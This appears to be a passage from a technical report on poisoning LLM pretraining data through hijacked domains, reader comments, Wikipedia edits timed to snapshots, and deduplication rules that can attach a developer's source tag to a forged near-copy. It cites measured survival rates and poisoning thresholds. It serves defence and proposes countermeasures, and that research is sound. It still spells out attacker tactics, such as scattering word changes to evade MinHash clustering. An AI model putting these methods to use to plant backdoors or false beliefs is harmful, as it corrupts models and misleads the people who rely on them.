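Other systems also keep trusting a domain after it changes hands. Maven Central, a public library of software components, checks only once that a publisher controls a domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that 15% of its publisher names tied to domains had outlasted the ownership they were based on. The figure was 24% for a cryptocurrency naming service that also checks once, but only about 3% for website certificates on newly created domains, because certificates expire. A version of the naming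 service that checks ownership on every use avoids the problem by design. A list of "official" domains that an engineer compiles once for a training pipeline has the same weakness as Maven Central, and it will get less reliable every year.

These percentages count domain names that no longer belong to their original owners, not attacks, and they don't translate into a rate for text corpora. Carlini and colleagues list 0.24% of the data in Falcon RefinedWeb, which comes from Common Crawl, as on expired domains. That figure roughly indicates how much data someone who bought those domains could change in a later crawl, but not how much false text anyone has inserted. A direct measurement would compare the dates pages were fetched with the dates their domains changed hands. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* would be a good starting point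 because it provides domain statistics for 96 snapshots and lists of addresses for three large corpora.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) fairly objects that the bought addresses and Wikipedia edits studied in earlier work make up only a small part of pretraining data. This small share limits someone who wants to change a model's behaviour in general, but it matters much less to a forger who needs a particular claim to appear under a particular domain name.

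### How common abandoned subdomains are

*Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) checked 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular domains and found exploitable weaknesses in 887 (1.8%) of those domains, including nih.gov and harvard.edu. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) summarises another study, which found that over 700,000 (0.5%) of 130 million domains pointing to cloud machines used IP addresses available for assignment to someone else. Silent Push, a security vendor with an interest in high numbers, counts 16,000 dangling subdomains across 12,500 government and large-company domains in its *Danglegeddon Report 2026* (2026).

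These are all counts of opportunities for hijacking, but Frieß and colleagues counted actual hijacks. They followed cloud-hosted addresses of governments, universities, large companies and popular sites for three years from January 2020. By the end they were monitoring 3.1 million host names and had found 20,904 hijacks, or about 0.7%. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, and one organisation lost more than 100 subdomains.

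The first cases were noticed when large organisations' hosts that had stopped responding came back online with similar "under maintenance" pages. Behind these, the hosts held thousands of other pages. Changes in content alone couldn't identify a hijack, since legitimate sites change too, and some hijacked hosts had valid security certificates. Frieß and colleagues therefore looked for changes that many hosts shared, inspected them by hand, and turned the common keywords and file patterns into signatures. This method works well against mass spam but would probably miss one forged press release on one host, so the true total may be higher.

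A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days, while some ended within 15 days. A crawler that visited a page every 30 days would have a 50% chance of capturing a 15-day hijack and would visit a 65-day one at least twice. Common Crawl doesn't revisit every page in every crawl, so the real chances are lower. However, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline all draw on Common Crawl, so one captured page can end up in several datasets.

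About 75% of the abuse was search spam, pages that use a respected site's reputation to rank higher. Quality filters probably remove much of this spam before training, but they are less likely to remove a forged statement in clear corporate English because it resembles the text they are built to keep.

### Government and university hosts, 2025–26

In February 2025, Portal and Burton, of the security firm Infoblox, traced a set of suspicious pages to a subdomain of cdc.gov, the site of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The host name looked like one for a forgotten test application. Its DNS entry still pointed to a site on Microsoft's Azure cloud that the agency had abandoned and an attacker had then claimed. By April 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the same group had attacked at least 30 educational institutions and several government agencies.

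In November 2026, researchers from the security firm Intruder took over five subdomains of treasury.gov for about $3 each. Faisal (2026), in *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each*, reports that the DNS entries still held the IP addresses of servers the Treasury had switched off, and that Amazon had since made those addresses available to other customers. The researchers reported the problem, and the Treasury's entries no longer have it. Ahmed (2026), in *Researchers Take Over 5 US Treasury Subdomains for About $3 Each*, found no report of stolen government data.

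Intruder's price suggests that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to taking over numeric addresses, at least for someone who will accept whichever hosts turn up. Frieß and colleagues found no such takeovers among the real attacks they studied, and attributed this to cost, because cloud companies assign these addresses at random from a large pool. According to Faisal, Intruder's researchers made 28 takeovers in a 48-hour sweep, but we can't tell from this what it would cost to get a particular host.

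Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes attackers who got into the DNS settings of government and school domains and used the domains' reputation to promote illegal gambling. CircleID's *Attackers Hijack Government and School DNS Records to Promote Illegal Gambling* reports two such operations in three countries and warns that ordinary website monitoring may miss them. An owner who watches only the main website has no reason to check a host name that somebody else created.

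Break-ins seem to be even more common. The security firm UpGuard searched copyright complaints to Google going back to 2011, because performers on the subscription site OnlyFans had been reporting pages that misused their names. *Government websites across 80 countries exploited for fake OnlyFans scams* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that the search found more than 2,000 government and university domains. *Tvůrci z OnlyFans odhalují hacknuté vládní a univerzitní weby*, in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, gives the number of reported addresses as 631,193. The attackers had added pages and PDF files to sites that otherwise worked normally, and some went unnoticed for years.

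UpGuard could find these pages only because they angered people who regularly search for their own names. A false report posted on a university server about an AI model might not provoke any complaint. The figures also cover fifteen years of notices, so they don't show how many sites attackers controlled at any one time.

### Which addresses are most exposed

A developer's main domain is unlikely to expire unnoticed because staff use it every day, customers would complain within minutes, and registrars send reminders and allow late renewal. But Thottungal Valapu and colleagues point out that those safeguards only help owners who intend to keep their domains. Nobody wants to keep paying for a finished project's domain, and a defunct institute may have no staff left to receive the bill.

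The oldest datasets in Carlini and colleagues' table had the largest shares of their data on expired domains, which is consistent with this. An abandoned project can also keep its audience for a long time. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) recounts how criminals re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. A 2022 report found that over 40 online shops were still loading code from that domain, and the code now stole credit card numbers.

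In the running case, the most attractive targets are therefore sites such as those of a closed evaluation project, a conference from five years ago, or an independent institute that once tested the developer's models. Their old pages have given their source tags a good record, other sites still link to them, and no current owner is watching for a false report.

The developer's main domain is more exposed through its forgotten host names. A private-domain tag gives them all the official site's reputation, including that of a forged page on an abandoned demo.northlab.example. With a host-name tag, that page would have only the demo site's reputation.

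Neither choice helps if someone breaks into the main server, because the forged page then has the same host name as the genuine ones. The developer is at least likely to find such a page and delete it. But any crawl that has already captured the page will still contain it, so the developer would also have to tell the people who train on that crawl.

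## Outsiders' text on trusted sites

If northlab.example has a comment box, a forger can get a false statement tagged northlab.example by posting it as a comment, without taking over the site. The crawler records one address for each download, so the pipeline puts one tag on the whole page, however many people wrote it.

Suppose the developer's 600-word statement on shutdown has 20 reader comments of 40 words each. Readers then wrote 800 of the page's 1,400 words, or 57%. One of them writes that he worked on the internal tests and saw the model resist shutdown whenever it could. During metadata conditioning, the model predicts that comment from the same tag line as the developer's words. Unless a heading such as "Comments" survives text extraction, nothing marks where the developer's text stops.

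This also makes the tag harder to judge. Tag precision counts pages by the right author, so each page must be marked either correct or incorrect. Marking this page correct ignores the 57% that readers wrote, while marking it incorrect treats a genuine statement as a forgery.

### What the domain shows on different kinds of site

| Text | Example address | What the domain shows | What it leaves open |
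|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | northlab.example/blog/shutdown | Which site displayed it | Where the owner's text ends |
| Wiki article | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Saturn | Which community could edit it | Who wrote a given sentence, and how long it stayed up |
| Code project | codehost.example/northlab/model | Which company hosts the code | Whose project it is |
| Preprint | preprints.example/2610.01234 | Which server accepted the paper | Who submitted it, and whether it is sound |
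| Forum post | forum.northlab.example/t/88 | Who runs the forum | Whether the poster works there |
| Uploaded file | northlab.example/uploads/report.pdf | Where people could download it | Who uploaded it |

On a code hosting site, the path in a page's address usually helps identify the source, because the account name comes right after the domain. But outsiders can often file bug reports on the developer's project, and the addresses of those reports also begin with codehost.example/northlab. The developer may also approve a change to the project's description written by an outsider.

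A preprint's web address is often only a number. The authors' names and employers appear in the paper and on a form that the submitter fills in, so they are cues like a letterhead. A forum may put a "staff" badge beside official posts. Ordinary users can't add the badge, but text extraction can remove it or turn it into a word that anyone could type.

Uploaded files lose even more context. A visitor to the site may see "uploaded by user 4471" next to the link to a PDF, but the crawler stores the PDF under the file's own address, without the page that linked to it. The crawl then contains a document with the developer's letterhead, downloaded from the developer's domain.

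### How often a comment reaches a corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how often text from a comment box would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid spamming real sites, they edited saved copies of these pages, replacing the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

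| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what is left after the step above it. The last three multiply to 5.5%, and deduplication removed nothing more. The overall estimate is therefore

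$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. The introduction to the same work gives 0.15%, a difference too small to matter here.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, so it shows how much text an attacker could plant, not how much planted text the corpus contains.

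The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered pages. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly. Some of those comments made false claims about a model's identity, such as which company built it, similar to our running case. A forger would probably gain more by choosing a page that passes the filters than by rewriting the comment.

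The 3.4% may be too high, because a page can display comments and still refuse new ones. In a separate, larger sample, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comment software, of which 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. The share was 21% for WordPress pages, but about 2% for pages running phpBB, a forum program, or MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. If only 23% of the 3.4% were open to the attacker, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%, though an attacker can also create accounts. Spam filters and moderators would lower the figure further, but an experiment on saved pages can't measure their effect.

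The estimate also depends on the pipeline. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, put the same web pages through three text extraction tools and then through identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one tool. For about a quarter of the domains with at least 50 passing pages, a single tool accounted for 60% or more of those pages. A comment on a particular site could therefore enter one developer's corpus but not another's. Li and colleagues recommend pooling the pages that pass with each tool, which gave up to 71% more text. Pooling would also give a planted comment more than one chance to enter the corpus.

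Advertisements are also outsiders' text, but they rarely reach a text corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automatically filled ad slots in the crawl and found no text ads. This is because a script loads the ad only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Even when they reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most ads were in separate frames, and none of the text they could extract came from the advertiser.

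### How many comments would change a model

For comparison with the 0.13%, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents mixed into pretraining data were enough to teach a backdoor, behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to write gibberish after the trigger, though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

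Getting 250 comments into a corpus at a rate of 0.13% would take

$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx190{,}000$$

attempted pages. Automated posting can reach that number, but the division combines two different kinds of text. The backdoor documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the survival test were about 50 tokens long. Those comments were also fluent English, and a long run of random tokens would probably fail the quality filter more often.

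A backdoor is also much easier to plant than a belief. Its trigger is a string that almost nobody else uses, so no other document teaches the model a different response to it. A planted claim that the model resists shutdown has to compete with the developer's statement and everything else in the training data about such systems. The claim also has to affect answers to questions whose wording nobody could predict when it was planted, whereas the person testing a backdoor types the exact trigger.

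In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared four attacks, one of which aimed to change beliefs. Three of the four had a measurable effect after post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The gibberish attack needed only 0.001%. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survived realistic post-training, and they warn that more complex behaviour may require more documents.

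Graf and colleagues tested directly whether comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, could shift a model's beliefs. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing small amounts of these comments, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence with the favoured name than to the same sentence with the rival's. Clean models, trained without the comments, did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size for the smallest and largest doses, measured as the comments' share of training tokens.

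| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, the larger models were more sensitive to the small dose. After tuning, the effect mostly faded, especially in larger models. At the larger dose, when the comments were formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. When the comments read like ordinary prose, the largest model's preference ended up 0.3 points below the clean model's. Differences of two or three points, averaged over three pairs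 of companies, could easily be noise.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the smallest dose, 0.001%, is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens. At the 0.13% rate, placing that many comments would take attempts on about eight million pages. The documents Slocum and colleagues used to implant facts were ten times as long as these comments, and belief in those facts usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A figure in the thousands is therefore a more realistic guide than 250 to how many documents it takes to plant a belief.

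None of these models were trained with source tags. If a trusted site's tag makes a claim influence a model more, a forger would need fewer comments on that site than these experiments suggest, but no one has tested this.

### Why the estimate doesn't apply to one trusted site

The 190,000 attempts would be spread across many sites, and the 250 comments that got through would have many different tags. Somebody who wants to place a false statement under northlab.example cares about that one site, and the average for the whole web is almost no help there.

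Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's blog has 40 posts with open comments. A crawl fetches half of them while the forger's comment is still up, 72% of the comments survive extraction, and 60% of the pages pass the filters, since the blog is well written. The forger can then expect

$$40\times0.5\times0.72\times0.6\approx9$$

comments in the corpus under the developer's tag. If the blog has no comment boxes, the expected number is zero. An average of 0.13% is compatible with either case.

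By the same reasoning, a developer should list the places on its own site where strangers can post. This takes a few hours and is more informative than any web-wide survey. An independent institute's site or an old conference site may have nobody available to make that list.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia's many volunteers undo bad edits, often within minutes, so an edit that a forger makes at a random moment probably won't reach a corpus. But many training sets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues showed that a forger could predict when a snapshot would copy a given article and edit the article just before then.

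In 2022, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each copied a block of articles in numerical order, at a nearly constant speed, over most of a day. If $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot and $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ the start of the previous one, which copied the article at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, the new copying time is about

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

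If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached the article at 9:10, the next one, starting at 2:00, should reach it at about 11:10. The forger edits the article shortly before then. Editors may undo the edit soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps it.

Carlini and colleagues compared predicted copying times with 18 months of edit history, making no edits themselves. They concluded that a forger could usually time an edit to within an hour of the article being copied. About 32% of the edits that people undid had lasted longer than an hour. Allowing for edits made too early or too late, they estimated that a malicious edit would get into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be easier targets because their snapshots take less time and run more predictably.

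Rate limits and bans would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia at once. But a forger targeting the article on one AI model needs to edit only that article, and can try again if the edit is removed before the page is collected. Any forged text that was collected would be correctly tagged en.wikipedia.org.

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would force the forger to keep an edit up all day. Bad edits last 2.5 hours on average, so they calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, provided the forger didn't keep restoring the edit. Alternatively, the archive could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five.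 Neither change would catch a subtle falsehood in an article that few people watch.

A pipeline could use a similar delay for comments, accepting only those still on the page in a later crawl. The delay would help on sites with active moderators but not on an abandoned blog. Graf and colleagues suggest a related check that flags pages where new user text has appeared between crawls.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the owner's tag

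The table applies three countermeasures to the six kinds of text, and asks whether each one separates an outsider's words from the site owner's.

| Text | Remove comment areas | Tag comment areas separately | Rules by path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | If the tool recognises the area | If the tool recognises the area | No, same path as the post |
| Wiki article | No | No | Only for pages that outsiders can't edit |
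| Bug report on a code project | Only replies, at best | Only replies, at best | Yes |
| Preprint | No | No | No |
| Forum post | Only replies, at best | Only replies, at best | Yes |
| Uploaded file | No | No | If uploads have their own folder |

Removing comments takes little work, because common extraction tools already have a setting for it. FineWeb and RefinedWeb both used Trafilatura, which keeps comments unless the engineer turns that setting off, according to its *Core functions* documentation. Dolma 3 used Resiliparse, whose *HTML2Text* page describes one setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content and another that skips any page element the engineer names.

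The tools recognise a comment area by the name the site gives it in the HTML. Docs.rs' *trafilatura 0.2.0*, a Rust version, looks for names that begin with "comments", "comment-" or "disqus_thread", among others. This is a fairly good signal, since the site's software writes the name and a commenter normally can't change it. But the rules could miss a comment area named "reader-voices", and they would remove an official section named "comments-from-our-safety-team". Removing comments also discards helpful ones, such as a reader's correction of the developer's mistake.

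Giving comment areas a separate tag keeps that text. The pipeline would cut the page where the comments begin and label the rest, for example, "northlab.example, third party". A developer using separate embeddings could instead add a third kind of writer to the earlier scheme,

$$k_i\in\{\text{pipeline},\ \text{owner},\ \text{outsider}\},$$

so that every token of a comment has the "outsider" vector, while the model can still read the post that the comment answers. The model might then learn that official text and comments deserve different weight, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did with its two random tags, but nobody has tried this with web pages.

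A separate tag relies on the same recognition rules as removal, and the comments those rules miss may do more harm than before. If the rules catch 90% of 1,000 false comments, the other 100 keep the official tag. Text with that tag is now more reliable overall, because most of the unreliable text no longer has it, so the model may give the missed comments more weight. The same applies to comments that removal misses.

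Path rules suit sites that keep users' text at separate addresses. An engineer could give everything under northlab.example/community a third-party tag, and treat codehost.example/northlab as the developer's except for the bug reports. Listing the areas to exclude is risky because the developer may later add a new one without telling anyone who builds corpora. It is safer to list the paths where only staff can publish, such as northlab.example/statements, and give every other page on the site the third-party tag. A new forum then gets that tag automatically, but so does a genuine statement at an unlisted address until somebody updates the list.

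## Copies, mirrors and rewritten text

A list of staff-only paths helps only with pages the crawler fetched from the developer's own site. Other sites often copy text, and a source tag names the site where the crawler found the copy. Penedo and colleagues attribute repeated text to aggregators, mirrors and templated pages. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web corpus, also cites reprinted articles as a cause, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* cites plagiarism.

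Copying can cause three different errors:

| Text | Address fetched | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement, word for word | scraper.example/news/881 | scraper.example | Genuine words lose the developer's name |
| The statement with one sentence changed | northlab-official.example/shutdown | northlab-official.example | A forgery keeps the look and wording of the original |
| The forger's page, saved by a web archive | archive.example/2025/forger.example/shutdown | archive.example | A forgery gets the archive's good reputation |

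The crawl record is accurate in all three rows. In the second row, the tag is also correct because it names the forger's domain. The worst damage there comes later, if deduplication treats the forgery and the original as one document.

RefinedWeb shows how the first error can arise without a forger. Its builders wanted to exclude Wikipedia, which other corpora already supply, so they blocked wikipedia.org, along with arxiv.org, github.com, reddit.com and other domains. Blocking a domain doesn't exclude copies of its pages on other sites. Any Wikipedia article in RefinedWeb therefore came from a copy, and a source tag on it would name the site that copied it.

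### Archives, proxies and translation services

Some services carry other people's pages under their own domain. A web archive stores old versions, a proxy fetches a live page on request, and a translation service fetches a live page and translates it. If the forger asks an archive to save forger.example/shutdown and the crawler then crawls that copy, a domain tag will name only the archive.

Web archives often put the original address in the path, so a pipeline can recover it and write a tag such as "forger.example, via archive.example". The pipeline should do this only for services on a checked list, because anybody can create a path like forger.example/northlab.example/shutdown, which looks just like an archive's.

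The right date for checking who controlled a domain also depends on the service. Suppose an archive saved the developer's report from northlab-evals.example in February 2025, and a crawler copied it from the archive in 2026, after the forger had taken over the domain. The archive's date is the right one, because the developer still controlled the domain when the page was saved. For a live proxy, the right date is the crawler's own. If the service translates pages, the wording comes from the service even when the original page is genuine.

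### How pipelines find copies

Exact deduplication computes a hash, here a fingerprint in the form of a number, for every document's text and keeps one document per number.

That misses copies with a different header or date, so most pipelines also look for near-copies. The usual method is MinHash, which *LSHBloom* (2024) lists in the data preparation for GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3. It works like this:

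1. Simplify the text. The RefinedWeb pipeline removes punctuation and accents and puts everything in lower case.
2. List every run of five consecutive words or tokens, known as a 5-gram.
3. Apply a hash function to each 5-gram and keep only the smallest result. Repeat this with many different hash functions.
4. Sort the results into buckets. Two documents match if they agree on every result in at least one bucket.
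5. Join matching documents into clusters.

If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of 5-grams in two documents, their similarity is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Each 5-gram found in either document is equally likely to give the smallest result. The documents agree when that 5-gram is in both, which happens with probability $J$. With $r$ buckets of $b$ results each, the probability of a match is

$$P=1-(1-J^{\,b})^{r}.$$

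FineWeb uses 14 buckets of 8 hashes, and RefinedWeb uses 450 buckets of 20. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 92% chance of matching in FineWeb and a 99.4% chance in RefinedWeb. At 0.7, FineWeb still matches 56% of pairs.

The forger could also replace one 20-word sentence in the middle of the developer's 600-word statement, so that it says the model resists shutdown instead of accepting it. The statement has 596 5-grams, and the new sentence changes 24 of them. The similarity is $572/620$, or 0.92, and MinHash with FineWeb's settings would match the two pages more than 99.99% of the time.

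A forger who doesn't want the two pages to end up in one cluster can change about 40 words scattered through the statement. This lowers the similarity to 0.5, where FineWeb matches only 5% of pairs.

Checking the matched pairs more closely doesn't help here. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also required an edit similarity above 0.8, but a statement with one changed sentence passes easily. RefinedWeb skipped this check to catch more copies. Its clusters can contain two documents that match a third but not each other.

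### Which copy survives

RefinedWeb and FineWeb keep a random member of each cluster. Dolma 3, the corpus described in *Olmo 3* (2025), keeps the near-copy with the latest crawl date. WanJuan-CC and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also prioritize recent crawls.

Keeping the latest version is a poor rule for provenance, though it makes sense for a page that its owner updates. It keeps a scraper's copy over the original whenever the crawler visits the scraper last. It also favours whoever controls an address now, so if the forger takes over northlab-evals.example and republishes the old report with one sentence changed, the forged version replaces the genuine one under the same tag.

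Other pipelines use a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already processed. It never misses an exact repeat, but it sometimes flags new text by mistake. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the predecessor of Dolma 3, used one to remove repeated addresses, documents and paragraphs. *DataComp-LM* and *FLUX* (2026) used Bloom filters to find near-copies as well. The FLUX pipeline discards a paragraph if more than 80% of its short word sequences have already appeared, and drops the whole document if it flags enough paragraphs.

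A pipeline that deduplicates with a Bloom filter keeps whichever copy it processes first. If the forged statement comes first, the pipeline treats the genuine one as a repeat and may discard all of it. If the pipeline discards only repeated paragraphs, it will probably still discard the one containing the developer's true claim, because the forger's version differs by only one word.

Some pipelines also remove repeated passages from documents that are otherwise different. RefinedWeb cuts every copy of any passage of more than 50 tokens that appears more than once. If ten newspapers quote the developer's main paragraph, that paragraph is removed from all ten articles and from the developer's page, while a forged version that nobody quotes stays in. Dolma 3 keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, but that occurrence may be in a newspaper article rather than on the developer's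 page.

| Corpus | Copy that survives | Addresses of the discarded copies |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Random | Keeps a list for surviving documents only |
| FineWeb | Random, within each snapshot | None described |
| DataComp-LM | First one processed | Still in the raw pool |
| Dolma 3 | Latest crawl, for near-copies | None described |
| Fine PT-PT Web | One per cluster, or all | Kept if the user keeps all copies |

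DataComp-LM's raw pool, which has not been deduplicated, stores the address, date and content digest of every page. A researcher could use these records to trace copies discarded later, but the pool takes up 340 TB, and the digest matches only pages with identical raw content. To find near-copies, they would have to run MinHash again. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers a corpus of European Portuguese, makes tracing easier by changing the standard software so that users can keep every copy and label it with its cluster's number and size.

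### How much duplication there is

Exact deduplication cut Dolma 3 from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, a loss of 67%. Removing near-copies then cut the remainder by another 23%. The rule of keeping the latest crawl therefore applied to about 3 billion removals. Exact deduplication removed nearly 26 billion documents, and the description of that stage gives no rule for which copy to keep.

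Most of these removals probably don't affect a domain tag, because crawlers fetch the same page repeatedly. The first Dolma gives the best idea of the proportions, since it removed repeated addresses separately. Out of every 100 documents, about 53 repeated an address, and only 7 more were exact copies at a different address, including empty pages. So about 12% of the removed documents could have had a different domain, though some of those were on the same site, as with a blog post that has a separate address for each comment. Near-copies would raise the figure, but nobody seems to have measured how often the surviving copy has the wrong domain.

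*InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) removed duplicates in the opposite order. Matching by content reduced its 9.5 billion samples to 5.4 billion, and matching by address then reduced them to 3.9 billion. Content matching compared pages only within a snapshot and between neighbouring snapshots, so address matching could still remove unchanged pages from snapshots further apart, as well as pages that had changed between visits.

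### One original and four copies

Suppose a crawl contains the developer's statement and four word-for-word copies on other sites. A pipeline that keeps one at random keeps the developer's address one time in five, so the tag is wrong 80% of the time. With $k$ copies on other sites, the error rate is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

FineWeb repeats the draw in every snapshot. If all five pages appear in ten snapshots, the corpus contains ten copies of the statement, on average eight with the wrong address. Penedo and colleagues had tried deduplicating across all snapshots, but this hardly improved the model and left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. In the oldest snapshot they examined, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed.

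The 80% figure assumes that the pipeline compares all five pages with one another. RefinedWeb split its data into 100 parts and searched each part separately for duplicates. If pages are assigned to parts at random, there is a 90% chance that no two of the five land in the same part, in which case the pipeline keeps all five, each with its own tag. Dolma 3 used 32 parts when it looked for near-copies, which makes the chance 72% under the same assumption.

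A developer who wants reliable tags could replace the random draw with one of four rules:

| Rule | Four exact copies | One copy altered by a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the earliest | Right if the crawler reached the developer first | Same |
| Keep the most trusted | Right if the developer is on the trusted list | Genuine text survives, if text and tag come from one record |
| Keep all addresses | Lists all five | Puts the developer's name on the forgery, or the forger's on the original |
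| Mark the conflict | Finds no conflict | Both versions survive, each with a warning |

Keeping the earliest crawled copy stops a forger who copies the statement after the crawler has fetched the original. But the crawl records only when the crawler fetched each page. For example, a developer might publish a statement on 1 March and a busy news site might copy it on 2 March. If the crawler reaches the news site on 5 March and the developer's site on 20 March, the news site's copy is the one kept. Publication dates can't settle this, because a page's author can enter any date.

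The rule of keeping the most trusted copy works well as long as the right people control the trusted address. But suppose four independent sites hold faithful copies of the report from northlab-evals.example. After the takeover, the rule would keep the forged version at the old address and discard all four.

Keeping all addresses is accurate for exact copies, but it lets the forger build a good record. If the forger copied a thousand genuine statements, forger.example would appear beside northlab.example in a thousand tags. Some clusters are also too big to list. RefinedWeb's largest clusters, such as one for a standard notice about a site map, each contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

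Marking the conflict preserves the most information, but the mark may not help the model much, since plain warnings did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' model from absorbing plausible false claims. The mark would be more useful to an engineer who has to decide which version to exclude. Nobody can inspect billions of near-copies by hand, so the pipeline should mark only clusters that contain an address from a short list of official sites.

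These rules work best together. For exact copies, the pipeline can use the most trusted address and store the others outside the training text. For near-copies of an official page, it should keep each text with its own address until someone has checked how they differ.

Copies can also change how often a model trains on a text. The Fine PT-PT Web pipeline gives a document more weight, up to a limit, if it came from a larger cluster of copies, and developers can use these weights in training. *Olmo 3* also describes the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but Dolma 3 repeats documents according to a quality score instead. If a developer does use cluster size, a forger could give the false statement extra weight by posting it on thirty free blogs, even though deduplication leaves only one copy.

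### One altered sentence under the original's tag

The "most trusted" rule fails completely if a pipeline chooses the text and the tag in separate steps. An engineer could easily make this mistake. The existing software already picks one text at random from each cluster, so the engineer might just add a step that tags that text with the cluster's most trusted address.

With only exact copies, this would fix the 80% error. But suppose one of the four copies is the forgery with one changed sentence. There is then a 20% chance that the forged text survives, and the added step labels it northlab.example. If the draw happens separately in ten snapshots, the chance that this occurs at least once is

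$$1-0.8^{10}\approx89\%.$$

The forger did not need access to the developer's site. The crawl record was correct for all five pages, but the pipeline moved the developer's name onto the forged text.

To prevent this, the pipeline should let two documents share a tag only if their texts are identical. It must compare the full texts, not the simplified ones that MinHash uses. Removing punctuation can turn "1.5%" into "15", so a statement that the model resisted shutdown in 1.5% of tests could look identical to one that gives 15%.

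### Tags on rewritten text

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. One such method is Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. They planted text in pages that had already passed every quality filter, split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

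| Planted text | Pages | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| A trigger phrase meant to unlock unsafe answers | 300 | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the artificial strings but left 65.3% of the claims meant to change beliefs. The unsafe answers also survived in 70% of cases, but mostly without their trigger. The 65.3% depends partly on how GPT-4.1 classified each claim as present or absent. This result is expected, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, including false meaning. If an attempt to plant a comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, as in the comment study, the chance that its claim also survives rewriting is about 0.085%.

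The forged statement would probably survive in the same way, and might become more convincing. Rewriting could turn a comment that begins "I worked on the tests" into a neutral sentence about the model's behaviour, with no sign that an anonymous reader wrote it.

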